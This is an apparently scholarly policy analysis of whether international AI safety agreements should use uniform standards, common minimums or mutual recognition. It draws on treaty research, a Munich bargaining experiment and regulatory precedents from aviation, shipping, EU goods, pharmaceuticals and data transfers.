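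A common minimum of 3 would bind only A, because B and C already exceed it. A would lose 1 and gain nothing, so it would refuse. But if B and C also accept A's approvals, and access to their markets is worth 2 to A, then A gains 1 overall. Recognition can therefore persuade a lax state to accept a minimum. This seems to be the best argument for combining recognition with a minimum, though B and C would have to set the minimum high enough to make up for the developers they might lose to A.

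Research on treaties is mixed on whether deeper agreements, which require more of their members, attract fewer states. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, call this idea too simple, because an agreement can be deep in some respects and shallow in others. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that the trade-off appears when a large group of states writes its first trade agreement, because their preferences differ most at that stage. They expect it to be absent from follow-up agreements. By their reasoning, a first AI safety treaty among many states would face the trade-off.

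### The case for a single number

Letting every state have its own level gives negotiators much more to argue about. The economist Martin Weitzman proposed in 2014 that climate negotiators bargain over one number, a minimum carbon price for every country. Separate targets would require 190 countries to settle 190 numbers, and each country would want its own to be low. A country that asks for a lower common price is also asking for everyone else's to be lower, which it may not want.

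Separate deals between pairs of states have a similar drawback. Thompson and Verdier observe in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* that a single agreement offers every state the same terms, however hard it is for that state to comply, and that tailored deals avoid this waste but require more negotiation. For every pair to recognise each other's approvals, ten states need 45 agreements and twenty states need 190.

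Private information makes bargaining over tailored terms even slower. In 2007, Harstad analysed two regions that negotiate over a shared problem when neither knows how much the other values a deal. If the terms can differ between regions, or if one side can pay the other, each has a reason to hold out and appear less interested than it is. A uniform policy reduces the gain from holding out, but it ignores local conditions.

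Suppose a tailored agreement is worth 10 a year and a uniform one 9. The uniform agreement could start now, the tailored one would take two more years to negotiate, and either would be useless ten years from now. The tailored agreement would then deliver 80 in total and the uniform one 90. If local conditions differ so much that the uniform agreement is worth only 7 a year, its total falls to 70 and the states should take the extra two years. Delay is unusually harmful with AI, which favors uniformity, but the rules of the EU, California and China also differ widely in what they try to prevent, which favors tailoring.

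### A laboratory test

Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*, tested Weitzman's idea with 500 participants at a laboratory in Munich. They played in anonymous groups of four. Each participant received between 80 and 200 points and could invest some of them in a group project. The instructions did not mention climate change.

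For each point invested, the investor gave up 1 and each of the four members received between 0.4 and 0.8, depending on their role, for a total of 2.2. The group therefore gained from every point invested, up to a total of 300, but each member did best by investing nothing while the others invested.

Before investing, participants chose whether to join a negotiation. Those who joined had three minutes to make proposals, under one of three designs:

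- **Individual commitments.** Each negotiator promised an amount for themselves. This resembles the Paris Agreement, the climate treaty of 2015.
- **Complex common commitment.** Negotiators proposed a separate amount for each member, and the plan bound them only if all of them chose the same one. Schmidt and Ockenfels compare this to the attempt to negotiate emission caps at Kyoto.
- **Uniform common commitment.** Each proposed a minimum for everyone, and the lowest proposal became binding on all the negotiators.

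The uniform design changes what a selfish person should do. Suppose someone gets back 0.4 points for each point anyone invests. Investing one more point alone returns only 0.4. But if that person made the lowest of four proposals and raises it by one point, everyone invests one more point and the person gets back 1.6. The return is 1.2 with three negotiators and only 0.8 with two, so the design needs at least three for the increase to benefit the person who makes it. No negotiator has to invest more than they proposed, so nobody risks being exploited.

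The software enforced the commitments in one set of sessions, with 212 participants, while anyone could break them without penalty in another set, with 152. Each person played five rounds with changing partners. The table gives participation as a share of all participants, and commitments and investments as a percentage of the amount that would have been best for the group.

| | Individual | Complex common | Uniform common |
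|---|---|---|---|
| Joined the talks, enforced | 83% | 88% | 82% |
| Commitment, enforced | 40% | 33% | 73% |
| Investment, enforced | 45% | 48% | 83% |
| Joined the talks, not enforced | 83% | 89% | 87% |
| Commitment, not enforced | 65% | 25% | 78% |
| Investment, not enforced | 34% | 34% | 52% |

The uniform commitment produced much more investment with hardly any loss of participation. Even without enforcement, it did better than the other two designs did with enforcement. Enforcement added 31 percentage points to investment under the uniform design, compared with 11 under individual commitments and 14 under complex ones.

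Complex negotiations mostly failed because participants could not agree on a plan. Only 43% ended in a common commitment, but those that did reached 87% of the best amount. Most participants said afterwards that they had not needed more time.

Another 136 participants played an enforced version in which all four members had the same endowment and returns. Investment was almost the same under the uniform design (57%) and the complex one (58%), and lower under individual commitments (41%). When everyone is alike, equal contributions are the obvious plan, so people settle on them even if the design doesn't ask for a single number. Much of the uniform design's advantage therefore comes from giving parties with different endowments and returns something obvious to agree on.

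### From the laboratory to rival states

Schmidt and Ockenfels warn against assuming that governments would cooperate more just by changing how they negotiate. Several further reasons for caution apply to AI.

Participants could see what every proposal would pay each member, whereas governments negotiating about frontier models do not know exactly what the other side's unreleased systems can do or how much a rule would slow development. Each government also has reasons to exaggerate how much a rule would burden it. Participants earned money only from their own results, but a government that sees another as a rival may reject a deal that benefits both if it expects the rival to benefit more.

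The promises were also easier to keep. Many people dislike breaking their word, which is probably why unenforced agreements still had some effect. But a treaty has to outlast the officials who signed it, and their successors may not feel obliged to keep it.

AI safety also has no obvious single number for states to negotiate over. A training-compute threshold would only determine which models the rules cover, and negotiations over everything else could resemble the complex design much more than the uniform one.

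The "uniform" commitment in the experiment was also a minimum that participants could exceed, so the result is better evidence for a common minimum than for identical rules. The commitment worked because everyone had to do more when the minimum rose, whereas in the example of A, B and C, raising the minimum from 2 to 3 changes only A's rules. If the lowest proposal were binding, A would propose 2 and the agreement would achieve nothing. The experiment is therefore most relevant to dangers that no state yet controls well, where a common rule would require every state to do more.

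Schmidt and Ockenfels write that among 192 countries, some will always oppose ambitious rules, so it may be better to begin with a club of major players and bring in others later through trade measures and financial support.

### Catching a breach

Joining an agreement and keeping it are different decisions. McEvoy and Stranlund (2006), in *Enforcing 'Self-Enforcing' International Environmental Agreements*, call the term "self-enforcing" a bit misleading because researchers have used it mainly in predicting how many states will join. A state that joins can still cheat, and the others will keep complying until they notice.

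Suppose a state gains 2 by cheating and loses 10 if the others find out and punish it. It will comply if it thinks the chance of being caught is above 20%. If a deeper agreement raises the gain from cheating to 6, that chance has to be above 60%. In Harstad's fuller model, better monitoring likewise lets states make deeper commitments.

A uniform standard makes some breaches easier to see. Inspectors look for the same thing everywhere, and a government cannot excuse a missing test by claiming that its own law achieves the same result another way. Under mutual recognition, the partners have to decide whether a foreign regulator that works differently is also working worse. A regulator can also quietly approve weaker applications without changing its written rules.

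But a common rule is not enough to ensure compliance, as the history of oil tankers shows. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea. Downs and colleagues report that discharges ran from three to more than thirty times the legal limit. The regime then began to require separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect. Both were common rules, but inspectors could check for the tanks in port, and ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which would cost its operator about $20,000 a day.

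States negotiating an AI agreement face the same choice. A rule that developers must "adequately mitigate" a risk would be hard to check, like the limit on discharges. Inspectors could more easily check whether a developer had run a specified test before release or stored its model weights on approved hardware, but a developer could do both and still release a dangerous model.

Even a numerical limit fails if nobody reacts to violations. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty restricted the size of warships. Japan later built the battleship Yamato 95% heavier than it had announced, and two American aircraft carriers were also over the limit. The US missed most of the Japanese violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding effectively to those that officials knew about or suspected.

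### Punishing a member or losing one

When a state breaks an environmental treaty, the other members usually punish it by suspending their own cooperation for a while. Gilligan notes that this hurts them as well, since they all suffer from each other's pollution. The same punishment would make no sense for AI safety, because if one state let its developers skip tests for biological weapons, the others would not make themselves safer by doing the same.

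Mutual recognition lets members punish violations more precisely, because a state can stop accepting approvals from the member that broke its promise and still accept everyone else's. Market access is what Gilligan calls an "excludable" benefit, meaning one that members can deny to particular states, whereas safer AI mostly isn't. A uniform standard doesn't make market access conditional on compliance unless its members also agree to shut out developers from states that violate it.

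States may hesitate to withdraw recognition. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a treaty has to enforce both participation and compliance, but that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. If the EU withdrew recognition from the US, European companies could lose the models they rely on, and the US would probably retaliate. A small state's threat would be even weaker, because developers might lose little by leaving its market, while its citizens would lose access to the best systems.

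States could make the threat more believable by deciding in advance who judges a breach. Trade law changed in this way, which Downs and colleagues see as evidence that deeper cooperation needs stronger enforcement. Under the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a government could veto a ruling against itself. The World Trade Organization, created in the 1990s, made rulings and retaliation automatic unless all members objected.

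Losing a member also affects the two designs differently. If ten states recognise each other in pairs and one leaves, nine of the 45 links end and the other 36 continue. A uniform standard stays in force for the remaining states, but they may be less willing to bear its costs. In the model of small coalitions, when a fourth member leaves, the others reduce their effort by a third. Neither design would achieve much if the US left, because so many of the developers it is meant to cover are American.

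Recognition is easy to withdraw, which can also be a weakness. A government might cancel it because of an unrelated dispute, or threaten to do so to win a trade concession on steel. Developers that know this will be less willing to rely on a single approval, so the agreement will save them less work.

### Keeping up with new capabilities

An agreement written for today's models may miss the dangers of later ones. Harstad explains that shorter commitments are useful when circumstances are uncertain because states can revise them sooner. But when states renegotiate often, a country that has already invested in clean energy can cut emissions cheaply, so the others press it to accept a tighter limit next time. Countries that expect this invest less before each round of talks. Similarly, the states with the best AI testing institutes could invest less in them if they expected to end up doing everybody's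 testing.

Harstad describes how states can reduce the problem by keeping old commitments in force while they negotiate new ones. If the old commitments are strict, a government that has prepared badly cannot escape them by delaying the talks. For AI, a strict rule that stays in force until all members agree to change it would also prevent the standard from lapsing just when a more capable model appears.

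Under a uniform standard, every change needs some form of common consent. Mutual recognition lets each state update its own tests as soon as it discovers a new danger, but that state would still have to admit models that a slower partner had approved under old tests, unless the agreement let it suspend recognition. A common minimum could combine a short treaty with technical annexes that a committee updates by majority vote. Governments would then have to accept changes they had voted against.

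### One institution or several?

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) ask in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* whether one international body should oversee AI. Many of their arguments also apply to uniform standards, because a uniform standard needs someone to interpret and update it. The two questions differ somewhat, since a central body could administer a system of mutual recognition, and states could adopt identical rules without creating a body.

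The case for centralisation is that one strong institution has more influence over governments and prevents contradictory rules. For example, the treaty protecting the ozone layer for years encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, potent greenhouse gases that climate agreements were supposed to limit. A single body also saves money, especially for poorer states that cannot send experts to a dozen meetings.

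The drawback they cite is that such institutions form slowly. Nineteen countries took eight months to agree on a 26% tariff cut in 1947. In the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. The Kyoto climate treaty took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. They expect AI negotiations to be especially slow because a few states have far more at stake than the rest, and because companies know more than governments do.

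A central institution can also put the whole system at risk if lobbyists capture it or it fails to notice a new danger, whereas separate institutions would all have to fail at once to do the same damage. But a powerful state or company may still influence many small bodies more easily than its weaker opponents can, because it can afford to send people to all of them.

Cihon and colleagues accept the trade-off between depth and participation and think it is particularly severe for a central body. For example, the Paris Agreement imposed few legal obligations, partly so that the US could join without a Senate vote. Cihon and colleagues suggest putting some subjects in separate treaties, so that powerful states can join at least a few. Barrett similarly proposes linked agreements on individual gases for climate change. For AI, governments could have one agreement on testing models for biological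 weapons risks and another on the security of model weights. Gilligan's result suggests that a single agreement could also set different obligations for different members.

Their conclusion is cautious. A well-designed central body could be beneficial, but a bad one that governments cannot replace might be worse than fragmentation.

### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing on the reason

States can sometimes adopt the same rule for different reasons, which legal scholars call an "incompletely theorised agreement". *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) recommends such agreements when a disagreement is hard to resolve and a shared practical problem is urgent. Its main historical example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which states with very different philosophies supported.

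Stix and Maas argued that AI policy scholars could support the same policies for different reasons, since some worry mainly about present harms such as biased algorithms and others about far more capable future systems. This seems possible for governments too. Chinese officials might want to keep weapons instructions out of chatbots to protect public order, and American officials might want to prevent terrorism. They could approve the same test without agreeing on which reason matters more.

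A narrow common minimum is easier to sign because states do not have to agree on the reasons for it. It may also be harder to apply, because the reasons behind a rule help people interpret it. Suppose a model gives vaccine researchers, whose identities the developer has checked, detailed advice on modifying viruses. A government that signed to prevent terrorism may find this acceptable, while one that signed to control dangerous information may not. The signatories would need a procedure for such cases, since they could not appeal to a shared purpose.

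### Signing before or after a crisis

All these designs assume that governments want to negotiate. Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, doubts that they will before powerful AI causes serious trouble. In Leicht's view, the US can deal with most of its AI concerns through its own laws and needs little from other countries. A proposal led by China would make Washington suspicious of anyone who supported it, and middle powers have neither the leverage nor the expertise to persuade the US and China.

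Verification also makes agreement harder. Leicht argues that successful agreements on civilian technology did not require states to share security-sensitive information, but an AI agreement might give outsiders access to model weights or details of training. That makes it closer to a disarmament treaty. This objection is strongest against a uniform standard with international inspectors. Mutual recognition could let each government test its own developers and share only the results, but its partners would have to trust results they could not check.

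Leicht also expects any bargain to break down as governments change their minds about what AI is. Officials might begin by discussing deepfakes and copyright and find, two years later, that their leaders care only about military power. The EU's AI Act nearly failed for this reason when political leaders took the subject over from technical staff.

Some of this has become less convincing. Leicht writes that the US has no regulatory standard to export, but California's SB 53 is now in force and several federal proposals are before Congress. The argument about incentives is harder to dismiss, because even a government that regulates its own developers strictly may not want a foreign government to have a say in how they are regulated.

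Leicht therefore recommends preparing for narrow deals that governments could sign quickly after a shock, such as a major cyberattack or an arms race that has become too expensive. Leicht's examples are the Washington Naval Treaty and the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme, which won the support of the US, China and Russia but did not last. Violations of the naval treaty also show that leaders in a hurry to sign may pay too little attention to how they will detect and respond to cheating.

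Leaders at an emergency summit are more likely to use short proposals that they can adopt in parts. A common test for one danger, with a promise by states to accept each other's results, would fit that description better than a complete safety code. Officials could draft this agreement now and decide in advance who would run the test and what would happen to a state that falsified the result.

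## What happened where other industries tried each design?

Governments have accepted each other's safety approvals for decades in industries where mistakes can kill people. Few of these industries rely on uniform standards or mutual recognition alone. States usually agreed on some common rules first and then recognised approvals given under them. The arrangements differ more in who checks the approvals and what a government can do when it no longer trusts them.

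### Aviation: a common minimum and audits of governments

The Chicago Convention of 1944 created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which has 193 member states and sets minimum standards for aircraft, crews and airlines. Under Article 33, each state must accept the airworthiness certificates and pilot licences that another member issues if the issuing state's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum. A Brazilian airliner can therefore land in Canada without Canadian officials certifying it again. A state may set stricter rules for its own airlines. If it cannot meet an ICAO standard, it must notify ICAO of the difference.

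Aviation combines a common minimum standard with mutual recognition, but for almost fifty years nobody systematically checked whether states met the minimum. In January 1990, a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel near New York and 73 people died. Two years later, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began to assess foreign aviation authorities against the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), not its own. It examines the government rather than the airline, checking for example whether the authority has enough trained inspectors. If a country fails, its airlines can keep their existing flights to the US but cannot add new ones. This restriction applied to Mexico from May 2021 to September 2023, and to Thailand from 2015 to 2025.

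The International Civil Aviation Organization made its audits compulsory in 1999. In recent years it has found that the average country has just under 70% of the required safeguards in place, so states routinely accept certificates from authorities that lack some of them.

Flying still became far safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of dying fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Better aircraft and navigation explain much of this improvement. The risk was more than thirty times as high in the most dangerous group of countries as in the safest, although the same ICAO minimum standards apply to both.

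Most regulators rely heavily on the authority in the manufacturer's home country to judge whether a new aircraft design is safe, which audits of governments do not show. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017 after delegating much of the checking to Boeing's own employees, and other regulators largely accepted its findings. Two crashes then killed 346 people. After the second, in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft first, the EU followed a day later, and the US a day after that. European officials reviewed the design themselves and let it fly again in January 2021, two months after the FAA.

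The 737 MAX is probably the closest parallel to frontier AI in any of these industries, because so many frontier developers are in the US that other countries would be tempted to rely on the American government's tests. But regulators could ground the 737 MAX, and they could not withdraw a model whose weights people had already downloaded. Investigators also recover the wreckage after a crash and publish the causes, whereas a model that helped someone make a weapon might leave little trace of its role in the attack.

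ICAO also benefited from being created at the end of the Second World War. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) points out that governments were more willing to make formal treaty commitments then than they are today.

### Shipping: certificates from a country the owner chooses

States negotiate common rules on ship construction, crews and pollution at the International Maritime Organization (IMO). A ship's flag state, the country where its owner registers it, certifies that the ship complies, often by hiring a private company to inspect it. Other states accept the certificate. Owners can choose among many flag states and pay for registration, which invites the regulatory arbitrage that critics of mutual recognition fear. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40% of the world's shipping tonnage, mostly for foreign owners.

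In 1978, the Liberian-flagged tanker Amoco Cadiz broke up off Brittany and caused one of the largest oil spills in history. Four years later, 14 European maritime authorities signed the Paris Memorandum, under which they inspect foreign ships in their own ports. Inspectors check a ship's certificates first and accept them unless they have clear grounds to think the ship does not match them. The port detains a dangerous ship until its owner repairs it. Under the main conventions, ports also may not treat a ship better because its flag state has not joined, so an owner gains little by choosing such a flag.

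Members of the Paris Memorandum carry out about 17,000 inspections a year and have recently detained ships in about 3% to 4% of them. That rate overstates the share of dangerous ships, because inspectors board high-risk ships about every six months and low-risk ones every two to three years. The members publish each flag's record. Ships with a badly rated flag face more inspections, and ports can ban them after repeated detentions. Delays are expensive, so registries have a reason to protect their ratings. Liberia and the Marshall Islands have long been among the better-rated flags, even though both are classic "flags of convenience".

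The inspections do not catch everything. The tankers Erika, which sank off France in 1999, and Prestige, which sank off Spain in 2002, both had valid certificates. The EU responded with stricter port inspections and an earlier ban on single-hull tankers. Since 2022, a "shadow fleet" of old tankers has carried Russian and other sanctioned oil, often changing flags or using false ones. Many of these ships avoid the ports with the strictest inspections.

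A developer that needs no customers in strict countries could avoid their inspectors in the same way. The statistics would not transfer well either, because there are far fewer frontier models than ships. If a country approved 20 frontier models a year and 4% were dangerous, its partners would expect to find fewer than one a year, which is too few to tell whether the regulator was careless or unlucky. Despite these differences, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) borrows from both aviation and shipping and proposes certifying countries rather than AI companies.

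### Goods in the EU: recognition first, then common requirements

West German law once required fruit liqueurs to contain at least 25% alcohol, which kept out Cassis de Dijon, a French blackcurrant liqueur with 15% to 20%. Germany argued that weak liqueurs could lead people to build up a tolerance for alcohol. In 1979, the European Court of Justice rejected this argument, partly because Germans could already buy many other weak drinks. It held that a product lawfully made and sold in one member state should normally be allowed on sale in the others.

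The Court left exceptions for health, consumer protection and similar aims. A government can still block a product if the exporting country's rules aim for a lower level of protection, but not just because their technical details differ (Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans, 2016, *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation*).

These exceptions weakened recognition where safety mattered most. *Regionalism in Standards* (Chen and Mattoo, 2004) points out that a strict country could refuse to treat a laxer country's rules as equivalent. The EU had been trying to write common rules instead, but any government could veto them, and they were absurdly detailed. One directive on how hill-farm tractors roll over had almost 20 technical drawings and a four-page specification of an algorithm.

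In 1985, the EU began to put only "essential requirements" for safety into law, by majority vote, and left the technical details to European standards bodies. The AI Act uses the same method, including the presumption that a company complies if it follows the standards. Chen and Mattoo report that the EU has since harmonised most of the manufactured products for which technical rules matter, especially where mutual recognition seemed to be failing. Correia de Brito and colleagues give a rough estimate that a little over 20% of goods trade within the EU still depends on mutual recognition, and another 15% to 20% involves unregulated goods.

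Chen and Mattoo cite evidence that the EU usually set common rules close to those of its strictest members, rather than lowering them to the level of the laxest. The strict countries, such as Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands, were also rich and influential.

Even the mutual recognition that remains takes a lot of supervision. Under a 2008 regulation, a government that wanted to keep out a product had to prove the risk, hear the company and decide within 20 days. Governments also have to send the Commission their draft laws on products before adopting them, so that it can object to new barriers. They sent 700 to 800 drafts a year between 2005 and 2010.

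Trust has failed mainly in product testing. Some governments let domestic organisations that lacked the skills certify products. The EU responded in 2008 with clearer criteria and a single accreditation body in each country, and the number of certifiers fell considerably. But in 2010 French inspectors discovered that the company Poly Implant Prothèse had been filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. A German certifier had approved the company's quality system, and the company had hidden the silicone from the auditors. Hundreds of thousands of women had received its implants. The EU later tightened its law on medical devices and made unannounced audits compulsory.

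An AI developer could deceive auditors in a similar way, for example by giving them a different version of the model than the one it sells. The EU is a poor guide in other respects. Its Court can force a member state to admit a product, and a global AI agreement would have no such court. Developers also keep updating their models after testing, whereas a toy stays the same.

Australia and New Zealand have the only other system in which whole countries recognise each other's rules for goods in general, according to Correia de Brito and colleagues. A product that is legal to sell in one country is legal to sell in the other, unless the two governments have listed an exemption. Although the two neighbours have similar laws and a long history of cooperation, they permanently exempted many of the products that can do the most harm, including medicines, hazardous chemicals, road vehicles and gas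 appliances.

### Medicines: twenty-one years to trust an inspection

The EU and the US each decide which medicines to approve and have their own rules for how factories must make them. After two attempts, they now recognise each other's factory inspections, but not each other's approvals.

The first attempt was part of a mutual recognition agreement that the United States and the EU signed in 1998 after four years of talks. It covered six sectors, and in each one the exporting side's laboratories or inspectors would check products against the importing side's rules. Heads of large American and European companies lobbied for it. Only the parts on telecoms equipment, electromagnetic interference and leisure boats worked, and they covered about a fifth of the trade the negotiators meant to cover. The part on boats has been out of use since 2006, because the EU added limits on noise and emissions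 to rules that had previously concerned safety.

For medicines, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had three years to decide whether the EU's inspection systems were equivalent to its own. It wanted to review EU law and each member state's laws and practices, and to hold joint training and inspections. The parties never finished this work. Canada assessed the same 15 countries in less time, so the task was possible. But trade officials had negotiated the deal, while the FDA would have been held responsible for a contaminated drug. An FDA official said the agency would not compromise its health mission to improve the balance of trade.

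The second attempt succeeded because the FDA did the assessments itself, country by country. The EU accepted the FDA's inspections in June 2017 and began to rely on them that November, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Two additional countries to benefit from EU-US mutual recognition agreement for inspections*. Agence Europe's *Mutual Recognition Agreement on pharmaceutical inspections finalised* reports that the FDA needed five years to assess all 28 member states. The FDA recognised the last one, Slovakia, on 11 July 2019. The deadline for the assessments was 15 July, according to RAPS's *Germany joins EU-US GMP mutual recognition pact*, and missing it could have entitled either side to end the agreement.

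The regulators have since extended the agreement in small steps:

- In October 2025, EMA began to accept FDA inspections of factories outside the US, after a pilot programme, as Taylor (2025), in *Euro Roundup*, reports.
- In May 2026, the FDA finished assessing the EU's inspectors of veterinary medicines, according to GMP Publishing's *EMA*.
- Vaccines for people and medicines made from blood plasma were still outside the agreement in June 2026, according to EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026).

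The recognition covers only routine inspections, as FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement* explains.

AI regulators could start in the same way, by accepting each other's inspections of how developers protect model weights. But the EU and the US took 21 years to get from their first agreement to full recognition of each other's inspections for ordinary human medicines, even though both had decades of experience with the industry. If AI regulators needed even five years to assess each other, the models and tests they began with would be long out of date.

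### Personal data: one side decides and a court can overrule it

EU law restricts the transfer of personal data to countries outside the EU. The Commission can lift most of these restrictions for a country by finding that the country protects data adequately. Such a finding is an equivalence decision, and since 2015 the Court of Justice has required the country's protection to be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. By the end of 2025, the Commission had recognised about 15 countries and territories. Japan, for example, added special rules for data from the EU and recognised the EU in return.

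The US has no general federal privacy law, so the European Commission approved arrangements for sending data to American companies that promised to follow a set of privacy principles. The first, Safe Harbour, began in 2000. In 2013, Edward Snowden revealed how much data American intelligence agencies collected from internet companies. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, then complained about Facebook's transfers of data to the US, and in 2015 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the Commission's decision. The replacement, Privacy Shield, began in 2016. The Court struck it down in 2020 because American surveillance went further than necessary and Europeans had no independent body that could effectively protect their rights.

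Companies had no general arrangement to rely on for nine months after the first ruling and for three years after the second. More than 5,000 companies had joined Privacy Shield, the second arrangement, when it ended. Most data kept flowing because companies switched to standard contracts that the Commission had approved, but the contracts carried legal risk. In 2023, the Irish regulator fined Facebook's owner, Meta, €1.2 billion for transfers under such contracts. A third arrangement began that year. The EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025, and the French politician who had challenged it appealed. The arrangement also depends partly on an executive order that an American president could revoke.

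Shared principles had not prevented the conflict. Science|Business' *EU/US divergence in data protection holds lessons for global regulation* (2023) quotes Julie Brill of Microsoft as saying that the US and Europe adopted harmonised privacy principles in 1980 and then took different paths.

The Court objected mainly to what the American government could do with the data, rather than to whether companies kept their promises. AI agreements could have the same weakness if a state supervised its developers strictly but exempted its own military and intelligence agencies. However, the Court was protecting a fundamental right that EU law spells out in detail. The Court has no comparable body of law to apply to, say, how well a model must resist requests for help with a biological weapon, so it might leave the Commission more freedom to judge another country's AI rules.

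### Laboratories that other countries trust

Exporters can avoid some repeated testing without a treaty between governments. Suppose a company in Vietnam makes a toy for the Canadian market, and a Vietnamese laboratory tests it against Canada's rules. A national accreditation body has checked that the laboratory is competent, and experts from other countries have checked the accreditation body. Canadian officials or retailers can then accept the laboratory's report with some confidence, without Canada changing its rules or accepting Vietnam's.

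Two networks organise most of these checks. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) covers testing and calibration laboratories and, since 2012, inspection bodies. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF) covers organisations that certify products, services, staff and management systems. In 2016, Correia de Brito and colleagues counted 90 accreditation bodies from 87 countries as full members of ILAC, and 74 members of IAF. The two networks have since voted to merge.

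The networks do not bind governments, which can still insist on a domestic test, but some governments have chosen to rely on them. The trade agreement between the EU and Canada, for example, uses accreditation instead of the slow process in which each government designates laboratories for the other. Relying on accreditation is cheaper than an agreement like the 1998 one, and it works even between countries whose governments do not know each other well.

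Accreditation shows that a laboratory can carry out a test properly, but the test may be a poor measure of danger. Laboratories that measure lead in toys can calibrate their instruments against national reference standards. Frontier AI testing has no equivalent standards yet, so an accreditor could check a laboratory's security and record-keeping more easily than how well it judges a model.

### What trade studies measure

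Economists have compared the two designs by measuring how much trade increases after states adopt them. *Regionalism in Standards* (Chen and Mattoo, 2008), one of the best-known studies, found that both designs increased trade between participating countries, but not always with the rest of the world.

The 2004 draft describes the method. It covers manufactured goods in 42 countries from 1986 to 2001 and tracks trade between each pair of countries in each industry. The statistical model removes permanent features of a pair, such as distance. It also removes anything that affected all of a country's imports or exports in an industry that year, such as a recession. What remains is the change in a pair's trade that coincided with a new agreement. The draft's coefficients translate into these changes:

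| | Trade between members | Members' imports from outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| One EU directive with common rules | +32% | +10% |
| Recognition agreement that outsiders' products can also use | +89% | +118% |
| Recognition agreement only for products made by members | about ten times as much | −38% |

Recognition seems to raise trade more, but the rows are not directly comparable. Several directives can apply to one industry, and in the model three of them raise trade between members by 128%. The tenfold increase may also be misleading, because Chen and Mattoo suggest that the industries concerned had hardly traded before. *Harmonization and mutual recognition* (Orefice, Piermartini and Rocha, 2012) points out that the recognition agreements in the study covered only test results. The table therefore compares common rules with accepting another country's test results, and does not measure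 the effect of accepting its rules.

Selection is a more serious problem, because governments choose recognition with partners they already trust. Chen and Mattoo consider recognition an unlikely option for countries whose rules differ a lot. Their model accounts for pairs that were always friendly, but not for pairs that became friendlier during the study. Suppose relations between two countries improve over ten years and their trade grows from 100 to 150 as a result. Halfway through, their regulators know each other well enough to sign a recognition agreement, which has no effect on trade. Trade is still higher after the agreement than before, so the agreement appears to have caused growth that came from the better relations.

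Orefice and colleagues, in a preliminary draft, tried to reduce this bias with data on 154 countries and 68 industries from 1995 to 2008. They compared industries in which technical rules often cause trade disputes with industries in which they rarely do. Better relations between countries should help both kinds of industry, so extra trade growth where rules matter most is stronger evidence that the agreement itself helped. The method does not remove all the bias, because companies may lobby hardest for agreements in heavily regulated industries where they already expect trade to grow. The draft found that both designs increased trade and that recognition had the larger effect because of shared testing. Correia de Brito and colleagues summarise the same research as showing that common rules help more than recognition of rules, but that recognition helps more for testing. If both accounts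 are right, governments might do best to combine common rules with recognised tests.

Some errors make recognition look less effective than it is. The data in Orefice and colleagues come mainly from the texts of agreements, which do not show whether anybody applied them, so an agreement that mostly failed, like the one of 1998, would still count as recognition.

The savings may also be modest. Correia de Brito and colleagues think repeated testing probably adds no more than a few percentage points to the cost of transatlantic trade, while all regulatory barriers together add more than 20%. Most of that cost comes from differences between the rules themselves. Recognition of tests is meant to solve problems with certification procedures. ECIPE's *How Important are Mutual Recognition Agreements for Trade Facilitation?* describes a survey of more than 8,000 EU exporters in which over 90% of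 certification problems were of this kind, rather than an inability to meet the foreign rules.

None of these studies measured safety. Trade would also rise if an agreement let more dangerous products through, so the results can't show which design would better protect people from frontier AI.

### Where recognition lasted

| | Common rules | What states recognise | Who checks | When trust failed |
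|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | ICAO's minimum standards | Airworthiness certificates and pilot licences | ICAO and the FAA audit governments | The FAA froze new routes; regulators grounded the 737 MAX |
| Shipping | IMO conventions | Flag states' certificates | Port inspectors | Ports detained or banned ships |
| EU goods | Essential requirements for most regulated products | Other members' rules for the rest | The Commission, courts and accreditation bodies | The EU wrote common rules and supervised certifiers more closely |
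| Medicines | None, but similar factory rules | Factory inspections | Each side assesses the other's inspectors | The 1998 agreement on medicines never took effect |
| Personal data | None, but "essentially equivalent" protection | Another country's level of protection | The Commission and the Court of Justice | The Court struck down two whole arrangements |

Mutual recognition has mostly lasted where the partners already had common or very similar rules. After the disappointments of the 1998 agreement, the Commission decided in 2004 that it was not worth negotiating more agreements of that type without first aligning the rules. The same year, the EU and the US signed a mutual recognition agreement on 49 types of marine equipment, which they reached fairly easily because both already followed International Maritime Organization rules.

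In the longest-lasting arrangements, someone outside the issuing country also checks its work and has a reason to be strict. The FAA protects passengers who fly to the US, and port inspectors protect their own coasts. The FAA can punish one country, and port inspectors can punish one ship, while the rest of the system keeps running. By contrast, the Court of Justice could only uphold or strike down the Commission's whole decision on the US, so thousands of companies lost their legal basis at once, including those that had kept their promises.

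The regulators who would be blamed for an accident also have to want the arrangement. Presidents and chief executives supported the 1998 agreement, but that did not persuade the FDA. Nor did it persuade the workplace safety agency, which rejected applications from European laboratories partly for not being in English. An AI agreement could fail in the same way if trade ministers signed it without the support of the experts who test models.

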